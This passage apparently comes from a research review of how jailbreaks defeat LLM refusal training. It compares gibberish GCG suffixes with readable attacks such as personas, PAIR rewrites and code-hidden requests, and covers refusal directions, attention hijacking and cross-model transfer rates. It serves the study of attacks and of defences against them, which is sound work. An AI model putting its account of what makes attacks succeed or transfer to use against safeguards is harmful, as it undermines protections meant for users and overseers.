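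Duan and colleagues also ran a version of the test that Ilyas and colleagues had used on images. They garbled 1,000 training instructions, left the answers unchanged, and fine-tuned models on the result. On a mixed benchmark, Llama 3 70B scored 74.8 percent after this training and 76.0 percent after training on the readable instructions. It scored about 63 percent when the instructions were random tokens or missing. The garbled instructions must therefore have contained usable information. Training a model on shuffled instructions would have shown how much of that information came from words left intact by the garbling.

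Duan's results make it plausible that a GCG suffix could carry a message, but they don't involve jailbreaks and don't show whether suffixes usually carry one. A GCG search usually starts from a row of exclamation marks and selects for a particular opening to the reply, not for a message that a model could reconstruct.

### Suffixes that carry a format

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, addressed the question more directly by looking for a suffix with a known meaning that would also break refusals. They had a model answer 1,000 harmless requests either as poems or as structured lists of points. For each format, they searched for a single suffix that would make a model give those answers. They then tested each suffix on new harmless requests, to see whether the format carried over, and on 520 harmful ones, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

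| Model | Format of the training answers | New harmless requests answered in that format | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Structured | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Poem | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Structured | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Poem | 74.2% | 66.8% |

The structured suffix broke most of Llama 2's refusals even though the search had never used a harmful request. The poem suffix serves as a useful control. It also came from cooperative answers to harmless requests, and it set the format just as reliably, but it had no effect on refusal. Learning from cooperative answers is therefore not enough to make a suffix a jailbreak. (On Mistral, a model with weaker safety training, both suffixes worked.)

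Zhao and colleagues conclude that some harmless features are strong enough to override safety training. This could also explain why words like "format" and "bullet" appear in the GCG suffixes that Zhu and colleagues printed. A less interesting possibility is that the list format is a side effect. A structured answer to a harmless request probably opens much as harmful instructions would, with a line of agreement followed by the first step, so Zhao and colleagues' search may have ended up rewarding nearly the same opening that GCG rewards.

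One test would be to ask Llama 2, in plain English, to answer harmful requests as a list of points. If it still refused, the suffix would have to have some effect beyond that of a request for a list.

Zhao and colleagues also made suffixes from harmful requests and answers, then attached them to harmless requests. One suffix turned the answers towards basic programming, and another made them repetitive. They found these effects by reading the responses, and they acknowledge that some suffixes had no visible effect. They write that those suffixes may have no feature or may have one that nobody recognised. The second possibility means that no suffix could count against the theory. It would help to know what share of successful suffixes have a consistent effect on harmless requests, and how often random strings do.

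### Translating suffixes into English

Another approach is to ask the model what a suffix means. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna 13B harmful requests with GCG suffixes attached and had it paraphrase them. The paraphrases often read like sensible instructions. One suffix included the fragments "laughed" and "mathematics", and Vicuna's paraphrase asked for an answer that used mathematical concepts humorously. When Vicuna answered the original prompt, it offered mathematical equations "in a humorous way".

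To test whether this example was just luck, Ji and colleagues showed people one of Vicuna's answers along with paraphrases of the same request with different suffixes. The evaluators picked the paraphrase that matched the answer 74 percent of the time. When Vicuna had summarised the prompts instead, they were right 68 percent of the time, and when it had only corrected the spelling, 62 percent. The paper describes a choice between two options, so guessing would give 50 percent, but its sample instructions for evaluators show three or four, which would make the same scores more impressive.

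Ji and colleagues then sorted 100 paraphrases by the strategy each seemed to use.

| Apparent strategy | Paraphrases |
|---|---|
| A particular output format | 25 |
| Computer code | 23 |
| A change of tone | 17 |
| Role-play | 10 |
| Another human language | 8 |
| None, because the paraphrase dropped the suffix | 17 |

They argue that GCG suffixes use the same strategies as readable attacks. The matching test supports part of this, since it shows that fragments of a suffix influence the topic of the answer. But a model asked to paraphrase nonsense has to write something, and it can easily turn stray words into an instruction about format or tone. If Vicuna produced the same range of "strategies" from random suffixes, the table would reflect how Vicuna paraphrases nonsense more than how GCG suffixes work.

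A more direct test is to paraphrase the suffix. If it works because of what it means, a faithful paraphrase should work too. Ji and colleagues weren't testing this, but they also used paraphrasing as a defence. The model paraphrases each prompt ten times, answers every version and follows the majority. The table shows attack success rates without and with the defence. "AutoDAN" in their results refers to AutoDAN (Liu).

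| Attack | Vicuna: original | Vicuna: paraphrased | Llama 2: original | Llama 2: paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 12% | 92% | 0% |
| PAIR | 100% | 40% | 86% | 48% |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 100% | 52% | 76% | 10% |

The readable attacks kept more of their effect, although AutoDAN (Liu) lost most of it on Llama 2. GCG suffixes lost nearly all of their effect on both models. So either the paraphrases missed what the suffixes meant, or the suffixes didn't work because of their meaning. Either possibility weakens the claim that a paraphrase reveals how the attack works.

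*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a thesis at ETH Zürich, compares suffixes meant to stop models refusing with harmless ones meant to make them answer in German. Akar began with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. He then searched for suffixes that would have the same internal effect. In some runs, he paused the search halfway and had another model rewrite the suffix as coherent text before continuing.

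Rewriting helped for German, where GPT-5.5's rewrites raised the suffix's success rate on new requests to Gemma 2 2B from 73 to 97 percent. For refusal, rewriting never improved results on new requests and usually made them worse. On kinds of request that the search hadn't used, success fell from 30 to 5 percent on Gemma 2 2B and from 50 to 40 percent on Llama 3.2 3B. The tests were small, with about 20 harmful requests in each set and mostly one run of each search. The search also resumed after each rewrite, so the final suffixes weren't necessarily readable.

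Safety training teaches a model to resist a plain-English version of "don't refuse", but not a request to answer in German. Even if the refusal suffix had a definite meaning, it might therefore stop working once someone spelled it out, so we can't conclude that the German suffix had a meaning and the refusal suffix didn't.

### Concepts inside the model

Since a translation can lose whatever makes a suffix work, some researchers look for meaning in the model's activations instead. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write roughly two million short stories illustrating 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they averaged a model's activations over the stories for each concept and used the difference between the two averages as the pair's direction.

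They then compared the model's state just before it answered a harmful request with and without a GCG suffix. The suffix moved the state towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. On Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher.

To check whether these shifts mattered, Scherbakov and colleagues pushed the activations in the opposite direction and scored how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. As a control, they used a push of the same size in a random direction.

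| Model | No push | Random direction | Against the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

Pushing against the named concepts worked better than a random push on both models and caused almost no refusals of harmless requests. The concepts are therefore related to the attack. But on Qwen3-8B, even a random push removed more than a quarter of the harm, which fits the fragility that others found by editing tokens.

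The concept names should be treated with caution. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading for one concept can come from another with a similar direction, and they selected the largest shifts from more than a thousand candidates. The names may also describe a suffix's effect rather than its meaning. Any successful jailbreak has to leave the model ready to write something harmful, so a shift towards "harmful-content generation" just before the answer might appear whether the suffix carried a message or only disrupted the model. The shift towards ciphered requests is more specific and harder to explain as disruption, but it was among the largest shifts on only one of the three models.

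## What does each kind do inside the model?

Prompts that look nothing alike can leave a model in a similar state just before it answers. Researchers therefore have to trace how gibberish and readable attacks each produce that state to find out whether they work the same way. The evidence so far suggests that gibberish suffixes crowd out the harmful request, while readable attacks weaken refusal in several ways, some of which don't stop the model from recognizing harm.

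### Activations and attention

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation, and updates that list in a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. One part of each layer processes every token separately, and the other part, attention, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives every available token a weight that determines how much information it copies from that token. The weights add up to 1, so a head that gives more weight to one part of the prompt gives less to the rest.

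Attention is the only way information can move between tokens. After the user's last word, the software adds a few fixed tokens to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model computes the first word of its answer from the activation at the last of these tokens, so a suffix can affect that word only if attention carries information from the suffix to that token.

### The refusal direction

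The refusal direction is a difference between two averages:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce (6, 2) and (4, 4), and two harmless ones produce (1, −2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 3) and (2, −1), so the refusal direction is their difference, (3, 4).

Cosine similarity measures how closely an activation a lines up with a direction r. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

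cosine similarity = (a · r) / (length of a × length of r)

The average harmful request has a similarity of (5 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5.83 × 5), or 0.93, and the average harmless request has a similarity of 0.18. If a suffix moved a harmful request's activation to (3, −1), its similarity would fall to 0.32, much closer to the harmless value.

A direction found this way might accompany refusal without causing it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested this by changing activations while the model ran. For each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they computed a candidate direction for every layer and closing token, then chose the one that best switched refusal off and on. Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, as when Gemma 7B declined to list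 the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

The direction therefore has a causal effect, but it may not account for every refusal. Erasing it from Llama 2 7B succeeded on 79.9 percent of a standard set of harmful requests without the model's default system prompt, but on only 22.6 percent with it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

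### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues then tested how a gibberish suffix affects this direction. They gave Qwen 1.8B 128 harmful instructions in three versions: unchanged, with an optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal signal at the last token was high with no suffix or a random one, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the optimised suffix.

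They also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal signal. These heads normally give most of their weight to the instruction. With the optimised suffix, much of that weight moved to the suffix, and the heads contributed far less to the refusal signal.

Random suffixes didn't produce the effect, so extra nonsense alone isn't enough. But the experiment tested only one adversarial suffix on a very small model and didn't include a readable attack for comparison. It shows that a gibberish suffix can suppress the refusal signal, but not whether it does so in a way specific to gibberish.

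### What 1,200 suffixes have in common

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied the same process on a much larger scale. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for one harmful request, and paired each one with 741 requests to get nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent.

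To find where a suffix has its effect, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the suffix from reaching the closing tokens. Blocking it from other parts, such as the opening words of the answer, only occasionally made an attack fail.

The path affects more than whether the model begins by agreeing. The researchers wrote an agreeing opening into the reply and blocked the same path again, and for most suffixes, more than 60 percent of the attacks still failed.

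They also tried the reverse on 300 pairs of prompts, each made up of a failed attack and a successful one on the same request. As the model processed the failed prompt, they replaced attention's output at the closing tokens with the output from the successful prompt. This made most of the failed attacks succeed, and also replacing the output at the first few tokens of the answer helped only a little more.

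These are causal tests, because the researchers changed one step of the computation and observed the effect on the answer. The path from the suffix to the closing tokens is nearly always necessary, and what attention delivers to those tokens is usually enough. (The replaced output also carries information from the request, so the second test doesn't isolate the suffix's share.)

To measure that share, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Attention's output at the last closing token is a sum of contributions from each part of the prompt. The score for one part is

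dominance = (contribution of the part · total output) / (total output · total output)

If the total output is (4, 3), with (4, 1) from the suffix and (0, 2) from the request, then the suffix scores (16 + 3) / 25 = 0.76 and the request scores 6 / 25 = 0.24. The scores for all the parts add up to 1.

They calculated this score for 30 harmful requests with six kinds of suffix: GCG suffixes, random characters or words, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, demands for a harmless opening such as a greeting, and a handwritten jailbreak that demands agreement. Averaged over the upper half of the model's layers, GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as any other kind, including the handwritten jailbreak. With GCG suffixes, the request's own contribution almost disappeared.

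Other suffixes also compete with the request, so the difference is one of degree. The researchers describe handwritten jailbreaks as strongly dominant too. Demanding that a model begin with agreement is only one kind of readable attack, and the comparison doesn't cover personas or persuasive rewriting.

Dominance also helps explain why some gibberish suffixes work on more requests than others. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and the share of requests a suffix worked on was 0.55 at the most informative layer, which leaves about 70 percent of the variation in ranks unexplained. The relationship held even when the researchers measured dominance only on prompts the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

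The last two experiments tested whether dominance contributes to an attack's success. In the first, Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1 percent of the connections from the user's text to the closing tokens. On a set of prompts chosen to succeed 60 percent of the time, GCG's success rate fell to 9 percent on Gemma 2 2B, 16 percent on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 24 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of general performance fell by at most 2.2 points. In the second, they rewarded the optimiser for drawing attention to the suffix. The average suffix then worked on more requests; on Gemma, the share rose from 11 percent to 21 percent. Both results support the explanation, but only for GCG. Weakening the same connections under a role-play prompt would show whether readable attacks also depend on them.

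### Do readable attacks also draw attention away?

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, argue that they do. They divided the attention a model gives to a harmful request inside an attack by the attention it gives to the same request alone, so a ratio of 1 means no change. During a GCG search on Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across attention heads fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. Three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

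A GCG search produces a series of prompts that goes from failure to success, but a finished role-play prompt comes without one. Hu and colleagues created such a series by replacing some or all of the words around the request with the letter "x". They did this with prompts from AutoDAN (Liu) and with many-shot prompts, which place a long series of example exchanges before the request. As they restored more of the original words, attacks succeeded more often and the request received less attention.

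This is weaker evidence than the blocking experiments. Attention weights must add up to 1, and a meaningful story probably attracts more attention than a row of x's, whether or not it is a jailbreak. A harmless story of the same length would have been a better control.

Hu and colleagues also tested a defence that concentrates each head's attention on fewer tokens, and it reduced attack success. They give two possible explanations. Attention may concentrate on the harmful request, which triggers a refusal, or on the surrounding text, so that the model misses the request and gives a useless answer. The defence restores attention to the request only in the first case.

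### Undoing one attack with another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared gibberish and readable attacks directly. They applied 25 types of prompt, including GCG, to 352 harmful requests on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well, they computed a jailbreak vector:

jailbreak vector = average of (activation with the jailbreak − activation on the same request without it)

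Activation changes from the same type of attack clustered together, even for GCG, which used a different suffix for each request. In the two Vicuna models, some readable attacks also formed wider groups, with persona prompts in one and fiction prompts in another.

Ball and colleagues then took attacks that had succeeded and subtracted one of the vectors as the model ran. If an attack still worked after they subtracted a different attack's vector, the two attacks probably had little in common. The table shows the average share of attacks that still worked. The Italian row averages the figures they give for each attack type.

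| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIM (an amoral persona) | 4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Request for a titled Wikipedia article | 13% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Translation into Italian | 36% | 15% | 4% |
| Random vector of the same size | 66% | 57% | 61% |

Subtracting the GCG vector stopped every readable attack tested on these three models, and subtracting the vectors of successful readable attacks stopped at least 85 percent of GCG attacks. Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks share a component and may work through a similar mechanism. Subtracting a vector is a causal test, and random vectors didn't produce the same result, so disturbing the model isn't enough to stop the attacks this way.

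But the Italian row makes the result harder to interpret. Translating requests into Italian worked less than 1 percent of the time on Qwen 14B, yet subtracting the Italian vector stopped about 96 percent of successful attacks on that model. The shared component therefore can't be specific to successful jailbreaks.

A likely explanation is that all the vectors start from the same place, the model's state on a plain harmful request, which it usually refuses. Subtracting any of them may therefore push the model back towards that state, regardless of where the vector ends. The common starting point could also explain why the vectors' cosine similarities were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. If two attacks moved the model to states as far from each other as from the starting point, the three states would form an equilateral triangle, and the similarity would be the cosine of 60 degrees, which is 0.5.

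When Ball and colleagues added the GCG vector to plain harmful requests, 79 to 93 percent succeeded on the same three models, compared with at most 19 percent for a random vector. This fits a shared mechanism, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a model answers once its internal state is far enough from the one that produces refusals.

### Harm and refusal come apart

One possible shared mechanism is that jailbreaks stop the model from recognising harm. To test this, Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites with nearly the same wording. Most of the successful jailbreaks lowered the signal along this direction at the end of the prompt, though the drop was much smaller on MPT 7B than on the other models.

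The size of the drop in the harm signal didn't predict an attack's success. Poems and prompts that bury the request among other tasks lowered the signal most, but weren't the most successful. On Qwen 14B, a persona called "evil confidant" lowered it less and succeeded 97 percent of the time. Ball and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and suggest that a model might sometimes detect harm and comply anyway.

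The measurement is also ambiguous, because they took their main reading at the end of the instruction, close to where Arditi and colleagues measured refusal. A signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones there could represent harm, refusal or both. When they averaged over all the tokens of the request, the drops were smaller on every model except MPT 7B. This ambiguity may help explain how two earlier findings that seem to disagree could both be right. Arditi and colleagues found that their suffix suppressed the refusal direction, but they note that Andy Zou, who led the work on GCG, had found with other colleagues in 2023 that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harm.

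*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) supported that distinction with a causal test. Shifting a model's activations along the harmfulness direction could make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Shifting them along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without reversing how it classified the instruction.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this separation in *HARC* to compare three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B: the DAN persona, PAIR's reworded requests, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code. They measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's prompt and refusal at a closing token, then measured both again over the first 32 tokens of the answer.

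| Prompt | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

The DAN result is what we'd expect from competing objectives, because the model registers the harm but the persona keeps it from refusing. CodeAttack looks more like mismatched generalization, because the model registers little harm when the request is in an unfamiliar form. PAIR may lower the harm signal because some of its rewrites of the request may actually be milder or more ambiguous.

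PAIR is also hard to reconcile with a simple account of the refusal direction, because its successful prompts produce a strong refusal signal and the model still answers. Chua and colleagues report that successful attacks generally suppress refusal before the answer starts, but their PAIR result is an exception. They took these measurements at layer 27 of 32, where the harm and refusal directions are most distinct. The two directions nearly coincide around layer 12, and a refusal signal that is clearly separate from harm late in the model may not be the one that determines whether the model answers.

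The harm signal also returned while the model was writing its answer. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals were then about as high as when the model responded harmfully to a plain request, but it had already begun to comply, which fits shallow safety alignment.

Chua and colleagues found the same directions in five model families. They left GCG out of the comparison because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it, but that analysis covered one suffix on one small model and measured only the refusal direction. We don't know where most GCG suffixes would fall in the table. A suffix that crowds out the request should lower both signals at the closing tokens. But researchers measure the harm signal at the last token of the user's prompt, which in a GCG attack is part of the suffix, so the result could depend on where they measure it.

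### Can one detector recognise every attack?

If all jailbreaks used the same internal features, a detector trained on some of them should work on the others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations at the end of the prompt whether an attack would succeed.

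On methods in their training data, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time for three models and at least 70 percent for the other two. When Kirch and colleagues held out one method from training and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically below 70 percent, and accuracy on individual methods was often worse than guessing. The probes did better only on a Mistral model without specific safety training. An earlier version of the work, by Kirch, Field and Casper, tested probes on Gemma 7B and included GCG among the held-out methods. The simplest probe was right 93 percent of the time on methods it was trained on, but only 64 percent, on average, on held-out ones.

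Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features. Another possible explanation is that the probes predict success by recognising the attack method. In the Gemma data, the most successful method worked 83 percent of the time and the median method 4 percent. A probe that learned which methods usually work would do well on familiar methods and fail on a new one, even if every successful attack worked the same way. Training only on methods with similar success rates would make this shortcut less useful.

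Some of the features the probes found do affect behaviour. In the Gemma experiments, Kirch and colleagues changed the model's activations until a probe predicted success. With a linear probe, which uses a single direction, this raised the success rate on harmful requests from 17 to 26 percent. A non-linear probe, which can combine features in more complicated ways, raised it to 74 percent, and using that probe to change the activations in the opposite direction lowered it to 6 percent. The refusal direction may therefore be only part of what determines whether a jailbreak works. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes could not detect.

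### Different routes away from refusal

Ball and colleagues tested whether pushing a model back restores refusal, and their results seem to point to one mechanism. Kirch and colleagues' results seem to point to many, but they tested something different, whether the same features predict an attack's success across methods. Both results make sense if attacks move the model out of the same refusing state in different ways.

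Current evidence suggests that some gibberish and readable attacks have the same effect inside the model, though they don't all work the same way. GCG suffixes, personas and requests hidden in code can all leave the refusal signal low just before the answer, but PAIR attacks don't.

Drawing attention away from the request can't explain every readable attack. A request in the past tense has no extra text to do this, and a persuasive rewrite mixes the framing with the request. A persona prompt does have separate text, but it can leave the harm signal high, so the model must still be processing enough of the request to detect that it is harmful.

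The readable attacks also differ from each other. DAN and PAIR have opposite effects on harm and refusal before the model answers, so readability doesn't seem to mark the main division inside the model. A handwritten suffix that demands agreement may have more in common with a GCG suffix, which has the same aim, than with a question about history.

The causal evidence is also stronger for GCG than for readable attacks. For GCG, researchers have blocked the path, restored it and changed its strength. For readable attacks, they have mostly measured signals that rise or fall, or pushed the model's whole internal state in one direction. AutoDAN (Zhu) would be a good attack to test with blocking and patching because it is the closest readable counterpart to GCG. If its suffixes were as dominant as GCG's, the crowding would probably come from optimising a suffix for agreement. If they were much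 less dominant, the unreadable tokens would be a more likely cause.

### How far small models can stand for large ones

The refusal direction is the best supported of these findings in larger models, since Arditi and colleagues switched refusal off and on in models with up to 72 billion parameters. The evidence on how attacks affect it comes from much smaller models. Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mostly on a model with 2 billion parameters and checked their main results on models with 1.5 and 8 billion. Ball's direct comparison of GCG with readable attacks used models with up to 14 billion.

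Researchers can also study successful GCG attacks only on models that GCG can break. GCG succeeded on 13 percent of requests with MPT 7B, so Ball and colleagues left it out of their analysis of that model. Results for GCG therefore come disproportionately from vulnerable models. If larger models resist GCG because suffixes no longer crowd out the request, measurements on small models will overstate how much this mechanism matters.

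Newer models may also differ in which token positions determine whether they refuse. The models in these experiments begin their answer right after the closing tokens, which makes those few positions unusually important. A model that reasons at length before answering has many more positions at which it can attend to the request again. A suffix that dominates the closing tokens might still influence how the reasoning starts, but it would have to keep the model from refusing throughout the rest of it. Testing this requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial systems.

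## Which kind transfers better?

Readable attacks seem to transfer to new models better than gibberish suffixes, although the clearest comparison used one small source model in 2023. Neither kind transfers reliably to every model. For new requests to the same model, gibberish does about as well as readable text, as long as the optimiser worked on many requests at once.

### Two kinds of transfer

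Researchers can take a suffix optimised for one request on one model and test it on a different request or a different model. Many experiments change both at once, so if the attack fails, the suffix may have been too specific to the original request, the original model or both.

The explanations for why safety training fails lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Transfer to new requests | Transfer to new models |
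|---|---|---|
| Input-space brittleness | Uncertain, because a strange input might disrupt refusal in general or only for one request | Poor, unless the models have the same quirks |
| Mismatched generalization | Good, if safety training missed the form of the request | Good, if the new model understands that form and its safety training missed it too |
| Competing objectives | Good | Good, unless developers trained the new model against the strategy |
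| Shallow safety alignment | Good for any prompt that gets a harmful answer started | Uncertain, because each model may need a different prompt to get started |

Two models can have the same weakness but need different prompts to exploit it, so a suffix that fails on a second model doesn't show that that model's safety training is any deeper.

### New requests

Zou and colleagues found that a suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on most new ones. Zhu and colleagues also optimised a suffix on a single request and tested it on 25 others. The table gives success rates on the new requests.

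| Model | GCG, one training request | AutoDAN (Zhu), one training request | GCG, 25 training requests | AutoDAN (Zhu), 25 training requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 44% | 78% | 96% | 88% |
| Guanaco 7B | 58% | 69% | 96% | 89% |

With one training request, the readable suffixes transferred better than GCG's. An instruction to set the answer in a fictional city fits almost any request, whereas GCG can pick tokens that suit the wording of that one request. With 25 training requests, GCG has to find a more general suffix, and its disadvantage disappears.

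Readability doesn't consistently help with one request either. GCG with a fluency penalty reached 70 percent on Guanaco, about the same as AutoDAN (Zhu), but only 34 percent on Vicuna. Both models are easy to attack, so results might differ on harder ones.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested whether suffixes also carry over to new subjects in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They optimised suffixes on 25 requests for models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers. On all four models they discuss, the suffixes worked more often on 25 new requests from the same collection than on the original 25. The suffixes also worked on requests for hate speech and requests about controversial topics, neither of which had been used in the optimisation. Most of the test requests were similar in length and style, so suffixes might do worse on longer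 ones.

### The first transfer results

Zou and colleagues attacked commercial models with suffixes they had optimised on several open models at once, testing them on 388 new requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimised on two Vicuna models | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
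| Optimised on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row uses the most lenient measure, because it counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked. The PaLM 2 figures also allow up to eight answers per prompt. But even single suffixes raised success well above the rate for plain requests on every model except Claude 2.

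Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues point out that in image research, attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. They suggest testing whether this explains the transfer to GPT-3.5 by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and attacking those. Copying can't explain all of the transfer, since the suffixes also worked on PaLM 2, but it may have made transfer to GPT-3.5 easier than transfer usually is.

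A longer search can also make transfer worse. In one run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the loss on the source models kept improving. We'd expect this if the search first finds something the models have in common and then starts to fit details of the source models.

### Readable and gibberish suffixes from one source

Zhu and colleagues used only Vicuna 7B as a source model and tested both kinds of suffix on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service.

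| Suffix made on Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| AutoDAN (Zhu) | 66.1% | 29.4% |

Azure's filter on incoming prompts doesn't explain the gap. It blocked 10 percent of the GCG prompts and 21 percent of the AutoDAN ones, so it hindered the readable attack more. The researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but their hand-labelled sample suggests this overstated success by only 15 percent on GPT-3.5 and 9 percent on GPT-4.

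The fluency penalty made GCG's suffixes far more predictable but did not help them transfer to GPT-3.5. Lowering perplexity is therefore not enough by itself, though these suffixes were still much less predictable than ordinary prompts. Length may also matter, because GCG's suffixes had 20 tokens, while AutoDAN's could grow much longer and usually worked best within 50. A comparison at equal length would show how much of the gap comes from readability.

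GCG did much worse here than in Zou's tests, where suffixes from Vicuna succeeded on about a third of requests to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues optimised on two models instead of one and reported the better of two suffixes. They had also told OpenAI about the attack before publishing it, so the company may have defended against it by the time Zhu and colleagues ran their tests.

### Thirteen open models

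Meade and colleagues challenged the belief that GCG suffixes transfer widely. They repeated Zou's approach with three sets of source models and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much the suffixes raised the success rate, because some models answered many harmful requests without one.

The results depended heavily on how the models had learned to refuse. Six (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families) had preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The average increase was close to zero on all six. Most of the others had learned only by fine-tuning on example answers, and some of these, including Koala 7B and Guanaco 7B, were vulnerable. OpenChat 3.5 had no preference training for safety either, but the suffixes did not transfer to it.

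Suffixes did not transfer reliably in either direction between Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat, even though the models are closely related. However, many of the suffixes barely worked on the model they were made on. Those made on the 13B model raised the attack success rate on it by an average of only four percentage points, so there was little to transfer. This part of the experiment shows that GCG had trouble with these models, but it is weaker evidence about whether a suffix that worked would transfer.

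The suffixes from Vicuna are better evidence, because GCG breaks Vicuna easily. Meade and colleagues searched for about 1,730 steps on average, compared with Zou's 500, and Zou had found that long searches can hurt transfer. But when they ran a version with 500 steps, Zou's original requests and Zou's way of judging answers, they got results similar to Zou's on the four models that both studies had tested, and still found no transfer to Llama 2 7B Chat. The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they tested different models.

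Meade and colleagues also used Vicuna to make prompts with AutoDAN (Liu) and BEAST, two methods that produce more natural text. These prompts transferred inconsistently too, and did especially badly on the preference-trained models. Fluency therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, and Zhu's results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may not hold for other targets.

It isn't clear that preference training itself protects a model. OpenAI used it on GPT-3.5, yet Meade and colleagues reproduced transfer to that model. They also trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by fine-tuning on examples and the other by a form of preference training. GCG broke both about equally easily. They suggest that the model's small size or its training data may explain why preference training made little difference. But this was their only controlled comparison of the two methods, so the difference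 between the larger models could come from other things, such as how much safety testing their developers did.

### What predicts transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes for each of four models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B). They tested each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Their judge, Llama 3 70B, agreed with human judgments on 98.65 percent of a sample.

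Suffixes transferred only slightly better between requests with similar meanings. Similarity of meaning explained at most 4.8 percent of the variation in success, and almost none on Vicuna. The particular request and suffix mattered far more. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. This suggests that a successful suffix affects refusal in a general way that has little to do with the topic it was optimised on.

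They then took three measurements inside each model, using the refusal direction r. If a is the activation at the end of the plain request and b is the activation once the suffix is added, then

starting signal = a · r

push = a · r − b · r

sideways shift = length of the part of (b − a) at right angles to r

In the earlier example with r = (3, 4), a suffix moves a harmful request's activation from (5, 3) to (3, −1). The signal falls from 27 to 5, so the push is 22. The activation moves by (−2, −4), which is almost directly against r, and the sideways shift is only 0.8.

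Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used all three measurements together to predict whether a suffix would succeed. In the table, a positive number means that higher measurements go with more success, and a larger number means a stronger relationship.

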